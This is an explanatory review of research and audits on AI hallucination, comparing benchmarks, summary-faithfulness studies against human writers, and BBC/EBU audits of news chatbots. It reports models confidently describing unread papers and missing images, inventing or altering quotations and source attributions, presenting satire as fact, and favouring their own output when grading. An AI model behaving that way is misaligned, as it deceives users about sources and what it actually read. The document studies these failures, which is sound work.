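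HalluHard consists of 950 opening questions about legal cases, published research, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Each request includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. For law, research and medicine, an automated judge takes five claims from each answer, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge instead looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one makes the whole answer count as a hallucination.

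Reading the full source exposes errors that checking the reference would miss. In one case, a model gave the correct title, authors and year for the paper that introduced SimpleQA, but stated that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

The table gives the percentage of claims that were hallucinated (for programming, the percentage of answers) for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

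| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped most in research and medicine, and slightly raised the rate for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in programming. It prevented invented references much better than invented contents. On the research questions, GPT-5.2's share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, while the share that the cited source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. For Claude, faulty references fell from 39% to 7% and unsupported contents from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to the many papers that are PDF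 files, which the models could find but not open. In those cases the models described papers they had not read, as Claude may have done with Illingworth's.

These percentages don't mean that models get most facts wrong, because a true statement attached to the wrong paper also counts as a hallucination. The instruction to cite makes such mismatches more likely. Half the research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, which few websites discuss. When two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims from ten research answers, the judge agreed with them 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and they agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore mean little, but Claude's fall from 84% to 30% is far too large for the judge's errors to explain.

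In the three subjects with citations, the rate rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, probably because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. In programming the rate fell, because conversations tended to narrow from building a program to fixing one function. Reasoning before answering usually lowered the rate, but more reasoning did not reliably lower it further. GPT-5.2's rate on the legal questions was 46% with no reasoning, 29% with a little, 34% with a medium amount and 26% with a lot. More reasoning also produced longer answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

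In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers (from local galleries, or with fewer than 50 citations) and others about made-up ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up items and more likely to answer wrongly about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough traces in the training text to make a guess worthwhile under ordinary marking, while a made-up item leaves none. If so, testing a chatbot with questions about an imaginary book will give too favourable an impression of it.

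### Whether another wording recovers the answer

A wrong answer can mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but this wording of the question didn't bring it out. Kim and colleagues propose a way to tell these apart. They ask the same question in many other wordings, under several instructions and temperature settings, and add no hints. A question that the model first got wrong then receives one of three labels:

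- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
- **Confabulation:** every version gets a wrong answer, and none of the answers admits doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, but at least one response admits doubt. Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know that the ark was Noah's.

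Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with trivia questions and questions from SimpleQA. They used 30 rewordings and found that about ten gave much the same labels. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed.

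This suggests that the models could be prompted to express some doubt about most of the facts they lacked. But a single admission of doubt among all the versions of a question is enough to move it out of the confabulation group, so a user who asked the question in its original wording could still have received a confident but false answer.

The labels help predict which errors existing remedies can fix. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of these rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty, and with answer-only instructions they corrected 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, though they too did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues argue that this gap does not arise simply because confabulations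 are defined as errors that rewording the question failed to fix, since the methods were given only the original question and the gap also appears with methods that don't use rewording.

Their results support the taxonomy more than the detection methods. The uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to responses labelled as expressed uncertainty, which often already warn the reader. Once the models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed on average half of the remaining confabulations, although performance varied widely between methods. Detectors that use the model's internal signals did better on confabulations than those that look for doubt in its wording.

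The main weakness of the test is that its labels depend on which rewordings the researchers try. Another rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper limit on the share of facts the model cannot recall. A model can also give the right answer by luck, which the test would count as knowledge. If a question has five plausible answers, a model guessing at random each time has a better than 99% chance of being right at least once over 30 rewordings. For a birthday, with 365 possible answers, the chance is only 8%.

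Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings did not make the right answer more probable. This rules out hints but not lucky guesses. The median share of rewordings that produced the right answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so luck may account for a good part of the 62%. A stricter rule, such as requiring the right answer in half of the rewordings, would better separate knowledge from guessing, but the threshold would be arbitrary.

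### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Inconsistency is also a problem on questions that are supposed to be easy. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that tests whether a model gets such questions right every time. It has 544 tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, wording or images.

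The researchers ran every task six times on each of 18 models. Their strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets 16 attempts right in a row, four on each task in a family. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct runs out of six on the four tasks, a family's score is

C(c₁,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₂,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₃,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₄,4)/C(6,4)

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of n. A perfect record gives 1. One slip in the 24 runs leaves five correct runs on one task, and since C(5,4) is 5 and C(6,4) is 15, it cuts the family's score to a third.

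| Model | Single attempt right | All 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

On average, about half of the points a model lost on the strict score came from tasks it failed in all six runs, and the rest from tasks it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra made few errors, nearly all on tasks it failed in every run, so asking it again would seldom have exposed them.

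Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because nearly every family had at least one success in 16 attempts. That is weak evidence, since even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded at least once in 99% of families. The distribution of errors is more persuasive. When one of the top 12 models made an error in a family, it usually got the other three of the four tasks right in every run. The tasks don't represent everyday use, however, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

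Few of the failures resemble invented facts. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading an image. In another 8%, the tested model overlooked the detail that had changed and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, as in Hu and colleagues' question about the car wash.

The wrong answers do, however, show how rarely models signal a mistake. They declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of cases. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 39% of the tasks they failed, against 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. With Gemini 4 Carbon as a second judge, the rates were lower but the three companies ranked in the same order. Nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether hedging is a useful warning of a mistake.

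### Comparing with summaries and with people

None of these benchmarks tests how accurately a model reports the contents of a document it has been given. AA-Omniscience and the questions from Kim and colleagues test recall, and a model can lower its error rate on them by declining to answer. Declining is of little use when a user supplies an article and asks for a summary, because the information is in the article. A model with a 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience could still report a correlation as a cause in its summary. HalluHard comes closer because it checks whether cited sources support the claims, but even a model with search may never have opened the sources it cites.

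Comparisons with people are even scarcer. Artificial Analysis publishes no human scores for AA-Omniscience, and in HalluHard people checked the claims but didn't answer the questions. A person without search tools would probably do far worse than Fable 5.2 across 42 specialist topics, but might say "I don't know" far more often. Without human results, we can't tell whether a hallucination rate of 57% is better or worse than ordinary human guessing.

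In Humanity's First Exam, four people attempted the original task in each family without calculators or other tools, and they were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single attempt, although the models' figures also include the variants. The types of task that people found hard tended to be easy for models, and the reverse. People made mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Each person tried each task only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the strict score.

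The human score also depends on which tasks the researchers kept. They started with 315 and removed every one that fewer than three of the four people solved. One of the removed tasks asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

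## Tests of summaries against the source, with human summaries for comparison

Summaries allow a closer comparison with people than quiz questions do, because neither a person nor a model has to recall the document from memory, and professionals already write many summaries for work. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) counted how often models turned a limited finding into a broader claim, and compared some of the models with medical experts. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated human and model summaries of five kinds of document without knowing who had written them. The human writers did better in both studies, by a margin that depends on the measure.

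### How a finding becomes a general claim

Peters and Chin-Yee began with 100 full articles reporting clinical studies and 200 abstracts. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries of these texts. Four of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Claude 2, were part of the project from its start in January 2024. The researchers tested the other six in March 2025.

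Two researchers then examined how each original and each summary stated its results. They looked for three features:

- a generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- any other result in the present tense, since the past tense limits a result to the people studied
- a recommendation, for example that doctors should offer a particular therapy

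A text with any of these had a "generalised" conclusion, and a text with none had a "restricted" one. A summary overgeneralised if its conclusion was generalised and the original's was restricted. Utrecht University's notice about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective".

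Such a change can leave out a lot of information. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, without mentioning the doses, the placebo or the 26 weeks.

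The table shows what share of the 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, had a generalised conclusion. The researchers used three prompts: a plain request for a summary, one that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce inaccuracies. They did not try every prompt on every model.

| Text | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
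|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 51% | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to people trying not to think of a pink elephant and then thinking of it, but they did not test that explanation. They also tried only one wording, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", so the result is stronger evidence about that wording than about careful instructions in general.

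When the models changed a conclusion, they mostly broadened it. Given the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted abstracts and narrowed only 3 of the 20 generalised ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's changes were more balanced when it was asked for accuracy, with 8 of the 80 broadened and 4 of the 20 narrowed.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was twice that of the abstracts and almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise. They classify the two models differently because the p-values, 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, fall on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05. The paper's stated cut-off is stricter, at 0.025, and neither model's result meets it.

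### Nearly five times the odds

The 100 full articles had human summaries for comparison, from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short digests of new medical research written by experts for other experts. These digests were not significantly more general than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the digests' odds of containing a generalised conclusion.

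Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as models being nearly five times as likely to generalise, but the figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of percentages. If 30% of the human digests had a generalised conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 68% of the model summaries did, a little over twice the percentage. The gap between the two ratios widens as the effect grows. For Llama 3.3's summaries of abstracts, the paper gives an odds ratio of 39, while the table above shows a rise from 20% to between 76% and 93%.

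The odds ratio of 4.85 also averages over models with very different results. Compared with the same human digests, the ratio was about 2 for the API version of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model, although Claude's summaries of abstracts had been the closest to the originals.

A more basic limitation is that the coding records how a claim is worded, not whether the evidence supports it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many generalisations are legitimate, but they did not judge which of the ones they coded were. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, so models had little room to broaden them. The effect therefore appears mainly in medicine, where authors tend to write in the past tense about the patients in their trial. Grawitch's *AI Overgeneralizes Science* calls the study careful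 but takes its conclusions "with a grain of salt", and stresses that its definition of overgeneralisation is very specific. Still, the restricted wording in medical abstracts is useful, because a doctor who reads that a drug "is effective" cannot tell that the evidence covers only 26 weeks.

*Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics, suggests that models may overuse generics in summaries because they overrate the credibility of such claims. It adds that a high rating is sometimes reasonable, since DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or a scientific consensus. But even a general claim that is well supported by the wider literature can misreport the paper being summarised.

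*Journal Watch* is also a high standard for human writing. Peters and Chin-Yee expect that university press offices, which have more reason to promote research, would overgeneralise more often, and coverage of their own study gives this some support. Utrecht University's notice says that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is for Llama 3.3 when asked for accuracy, and it measures how often conclusions were broader, not how often they were inaccurate. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* lists Llama among the models that did worse than the experts, but the study didn't compare Llama with the experts.

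### Newer models and human writers, rated side by side

Liu and colleagues tested a later generation of models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They measured overall faithfulness and other qualities instead of repeating the count of overgeneralisations. The documents were Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. Each came with a human-written summary.

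For each of 1,820 of these documents, three graders saw the source and six summaries, one human and five from models, in random order. Nobody told them that one was by a person. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. Liu and colleagues chose the graders through a trial round, in which only 167 of 787 applicants agreed closely enough with experts to qualify.

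Graders ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the comparison. On a scale with a maximum of five, it scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. The human lead in content was therefore consistent but modest, and the high win rate doesn't mean that graders found the model summaries poor.

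When the five models judged the summaries, with none judging its own, they preferred the human ones even more often, in 70% to 95% of pairings. Longer sources also seem to widen the gap. In the models' scores for summaries of research papers, the human lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers to 0.57 for the longest third.

Liu and colleagues had 81 people write 120 new summaries, which addresses the possibility that the original human ones were unusually good or that the models had seen them in training. With the new summaries, the human lead in faithfulness grew on all five kinds of document, and for research papers it rose from 0.37 to 0.45 points. The writers could spend up to two hours on each summary and consult reference works, but could not use AI. The study therefore shows what capable people can do with time and care, which isn't necessarily what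 a busy reader would produce.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7, but in Liu and colleagues' study the same difference hardly affected faithfulness. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that asking for accuracy backfired, whereas detailed instructions helped a little in Liu and colleagues' study. Human summaries were judged more faithful than the models' 74% of the time when the models got a one-sentence request, and 68% when they got full guidance, which for most documents forbade adding anything absent from the source. Asking the models to check and revise their drafts lowered this to 64%. Liu and colleagues tested newer models and used a broader measure, so their results don't refute the earlier ones, but they are evidence against a general rule that asking for accuracy backfires.

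### True additions that count as errors

Liu and colleagues also checked the summaries with four automatic methods that split each summary into separate statements and look for evidence for each one. The result depends on where a method can look for evidence, because checking against the source alone penalises the true background information that human writers often add.

Suppose a paper reports that a compound cut the number of *Plasmodium* parasites in 80 infected mice by 60%, and assumes that its readers know what *Plasmodium* is. A journalist and a model each write a summary containing four claims:

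| Writer | Claim | Paper alone | Paper and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | The compound cut parasites by 60% | Supported | Supported |
| Journalist | The experiment used 80 mice | Supported | Supported |
| Journalist | The parasite causes malaria | Unsupported | Supported |
| Journalist | Mosquitoes spread malaria | Unsupported | Supported |
| Model | The compound cut parasites by 60% | Supported | Supported |
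| Model | The experiment used 80 mice | Supported | Supported |
| Model | The mice had *Plasmodium* infections | Supported | Supported |
| Model | The compound had no side effects | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The model scores 75% and the journalist 50% when the paper is the only evidence. Adding a web search raises the journalist's score to 100% and leaves the model's at 75%. The ranking reverses although neither text has changed, and only the second result reflects that the model invented a safety finding.

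Something similar happened in the study. The next table gives the average scores when the checkers could use only the source.

| Source and human text | Human | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels, editors' synopses (CNNSum) | 84% | 78% |
| Research papers, news articles about them (SciNews) | 69% | 74% |
| Groups of news articles, combined summaries (DiverseSumm) | 82% | 75% |
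| Conference talks, abstracts of the papers (VISTA) | 80% | 73% |
| European Union laws, official summaries (EurLexSum) | 85% | 79% |

On SciNews, all five models scored higher than the human writers. When the checkers could also search the web, the human score on SciNews rose to about the level of the other four collections, and people scored 4 to 13 percentage points higher than the models overall, depending on the method. Liu and colleagues conclude that people more often add background on purpose, while models more often add made-up information. The rise in the human score on SciNews fits this explanation, but they don't report how many additions were of each kind. Checkers using only the source rejected 15% of the claims even in the official summaries of laws, so they probably rejected some claims by mistake.

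A web search shows whether a statement is true, but a true statement may still misreport the source. If a writer summarised the mouse experiment as showing that mosquitoes spread malaria, a checker could confirm the fact online and miss the false attribution. An overgeneralised claim could also pass if other studies supported it. A reader who wants to know what a particular paper found therefore needs the summary checked against that paper alone, with some allowance for background that the writer clearly presents as background.

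### Why earlier studies favoured the models

Source-only checking is one reason why earlier research found models as good as people or better. Another is that some of the human summaries weren't written as summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2024), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues asked people to judge summaries from two standard collections. In one, the set of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had used, graders found 97% of the summaries by a version of GPT-3 faithful, but only 37% of the human ones. Those human summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which journalists write to lead into a story and which can contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

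Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues then paid freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles properly. Graders now rated the model and the freelancers about equally overall, but individual graders consistently preferred one or the other, and their preferences cancelled out.

Liu and colleagues also blame the way researchers asked for judgements. They cite a 2023 paper by Pu, Gao and Wan, *Summarization is (almost) Dead*, which found that people preferred models' summaries and concluded that conventional research on summarization was no longer needed. When people give only an overall preference, smooth prose can make up for thin or inaccurate content. When each quality is marked separately, the models' summaries score higher than people's on coherence but lower on faithfulness.

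Another problem with using models as judges is that they tend to score their own output more generously. When Liu and colleagues included each model's scores for its own summaries, the human summaries' lead in faithfulness over Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points, even though Claude was only one of five judges.

None of this fully explains why a version of GPT-3 could match freelance writers when GPT-5.4 could not match the people in the later study. The length of the sources may be part of the reason. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues asked for summaries of news articles in one to three sentences, and the model's summaries were already almost perfectly faithful, which left the freelancers little room to do better. There are more ways to misrepresent a novel, a law or a research paper. The two results are compatible if models have caught up with people on short news articles but still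 trail them on long or technical documents.

### Errors in an abstract and in a book

Liu and colleagues gave the five models the text of their own paper, then unpublished, and asked for an abstract that made no claims beyond it. Every abstract contained one or two errors, eight in all. Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong statistic for agreement between graders and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. GPT-5.4 reported that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT-5.4 itself had. Qwen3.5 invented a range of scores for one of the fact-checking methods. By the definitions given earlier, five of the eight errors contradict the paper and three add something it doesn't support.

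All of these errors are small, specific and hard to spot without the paper, and one may not be an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that letting models mark their own work mainly raised their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues correct this to coherence and conciseness, but their own figures show that Gemini was right about faithfulness. Self-marking cut the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, compared with 0.08 on coherence, 0.07 on conciseness and 0.06 on informativeness.

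The human abstract, which served as the correct version, also overclaims. It states that human summaries are more reliable "particularly for claims involving reasoning or synthesis", but the paper's fact-checking results don't separate such claims from others. Illingworth complains of this kind of error in models, but here people made it when summarising their own work.

Contradictions seem to be much rarer in summaries of books. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models 16 novels, most of them published too recently to be in the training data, and asked 814 questions that each called for a short summary. The six main models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024. Between 45% and 64% of their sentences were faithful. Of the errors, 95% were extrinsic and 5% were intrinsic.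 Nearly all the intrinsic errors were wrong relationships between things or confused names or numbers.

The 95% is probably too high. The novels averaged about 100,000 tokens, but GPT-4o graded each answer against only the passage of about 4,000 tokens that the question came from. A correct detail from another chapter would therefore look like an invention, which would also make the models seem less faithful than they were. Experts agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts about 92% of the time, but it is unclear from the paper whether they looked beyond the passage. The finding is good evidence that the models of 2024 seldom reversed what they had read, but weaker evidence of how much they invented.

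Deng and colleagues also measured omissions, which the usual definition of faithfulness ignores. The models' answers included between 76% and 95% of a passage's main points, but only 11% to 38% of its fine details. They were especially likely to omit details from the middle of a book. A short answer has to leave out most details, so omitting them isn't a fault in itself. An omission matters when the missing detail limits the finding, as the one-year result does in the invented yoga trial.

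### What graders let through

The comparisons between people and models rely on graders to notice errors, and graders miss many. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual rule, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou suspected that people accept a summary when most of it is right.

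To test this, they had five language models judge every sentence separately, giving 1 for a faithful sentence and 0 for an unfaithful one. A three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence has a minimum score of 0 and a mean of 0.67. Graders' labels should be closer to the minimum if they follow the rule, and closer to the mean if they go by a general impression. The mean matched the labels better for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

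This evidence is indirect, because one mistaken verdict by a model judge affects the minimum more than the mean. Zhang, Feng and Zhou checked 492 sentences by hand and found that the judges were accurate enough for the comparison to hold. For more direct evidence, they looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful. In the four collections, between 2% and 40% of these summaries had at least one sentence that all five judges flagged. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against their sources and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

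Paid online workers did little better in Deng and colleagues' study. Even the majority vote of three workers on whether a sentence was faithful matched the experts' decision only 68% of the time, while guessing would have matched it about 50% of the time.

Liu and colleagues screened their graders more strictly and used marks out of five, which are meant to give partial credit, so their study doesn't break the rule in the same way. But a summary with nine accurate sentences and one invented finding can still earn a good mark for faithfulness. Graders can overlook errors in human summaries too, so this needn't favour either models or humans. It does make human ratings a poor guide to how often summaries contain at least one serious error, which may be what readers most want to know.

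### When the source is missing

All of these tests supply a source. OpenAI has also tested models without one, by removing the images from questions about images and giving the questions to o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, and to its successors. The models should say that there is no image, but they have described it as if they had seen it, much as the models in Fan and colleagues' study described papers they could not open. Misreading cannot explain these answers, because there was nothing to read. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-5.2, has separate sections on hallucinations and deception, and a confident description of a missing image could plausibly go in either.

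## Audits of chatbots and search summaries in public use

When people ask a chatbot about the news or type a question into Google, the product finds its own sources, writes an answer and usually adds links. Users have not read the linked pages, so they can easily miss an error that would be obvious next to the original. Journalists and academics have audited such answers.

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?". Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material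 where possible.

Journalists at the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", which means adding a value judgement that the cited source doesn't contain. On each point, they rated an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind.

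| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant issue with sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the average considerably. Without it, about 34% of the answers would have had a significant issue. The four assistants were much closer on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of each one's answers and 20% overall.

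"Sourcing" covers several faults. Perplexity made an extrinsic error when it wrote that *Tagesschau*, a German news programme, describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, because the *Tagesschau* report it cited doesn't do so. An answer without links also counts as a sourcing problem, even if it is accurate, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. For example, it explained the causes of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News" but listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

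No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suggests that the request to use a particular broadcaster's material may have led Gemini to write an attribution without giving a source. Few ordinary users make such a request, so the 72% figure probably overstates how often they would meet this fault.

The accuracy figure also combines different kinds of error. Many of the errors were out-of-date facts, and some of those were faithful to a source. Copilot told the BBC that a trial of a bird flu vaccine was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Other answers were wrong even though the assistant had the right information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster,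 Musk had not given one.

The error rate depended heavily on the question. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

### Altered quotations and a joke reported as news

Direct quotations are a strict test of faithfulness because they should match the source exactly. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

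Some of the altered quotations kept roughly the original sense. The BBC had quoted Sharon Graham, head of the Unite union, saying its members could not afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". In Perplexity's version, they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions" of that size "without any compensation". This would be an acceptable paraphrase, but Perplexity put it in quotation marks under the heading "Key Quotes". The same answer contained two other quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

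Other alterations changed the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed the end of the quotation to say that they "remain unmet", which turned a statement about the rules into a judgement about Türkiye. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to President Zelensky, although the page it cited named the right speaker.

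ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had called them "a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. Radio-Canada's evaluator thought ChatGPT had probably taken the phrase from those reports.

The worst answer described in the audit came from Gemini, when Radio France asked whether Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that he allegedly had, according to a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts", and quoted the segment as saying that Musk had "quite an erection in his right arm". Gemini did not mention that the segment is satire. It also added "non, non" to the end of another quotation from the segment, and its source link led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of this material. The evaluator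 objected that Gemini was conveying false information in Radio France's name.

The second quotation was close to the transcript apart from the added words and a change of tense, so a checker that compared the answer with the transcript sentence by sentence might have passed most of it. The serious error was leaving out that the speaker was joking, and because the link was wrong, readers had no easy way to find out. In a similar case, Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, and Perplexity based part of an otherwise factual answer on a satirical column.

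### Fewer refusals and fewer serious faults

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), including extra questions that individual broadcasters added. In an earlier BBC audit of answers from December 2024, assistants refused 3%. The EBU takes the fall as a sign that assistants have become more willing to answer, whether or not they can answer well, and cites the argument of Kalai and colleagues that tests reward guessing.

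Most of these questions had answers that a good search would find, so a low refusal rate is a problem only when nobody knows the answer yet. A BBC journalist noted that in that situation Gemini tried "to fill the gap with explanation" instead of stating the limits of what was known.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions on which the chatbots repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero (NewsGuard, 2025). The end of refusals can account for about half of the increase. In 2024 the chatbots repeated the claim in about 26% of the answers they gave, so answering every question at that rate would have raised the total from 18% to 26%. The other half came from the chatbots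 repeating the claim in a larger share of the answers they gave. The share of questions answered without repeating the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots now answered many questions they would previously have declined.

The BBC's own results improved between its two audits. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity improved on that measure. The comparison may understate the progress because the second audit used free versions, while the first used paid versions of three of the four assistants.

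These products have changed a great deal since mid-2025, when the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and the free Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hallucination rate of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis quiz has fallen steeply. That quiz tests recall rather than news, but the fall is reason enough not to assume that Gemini's 76% describes the current product.

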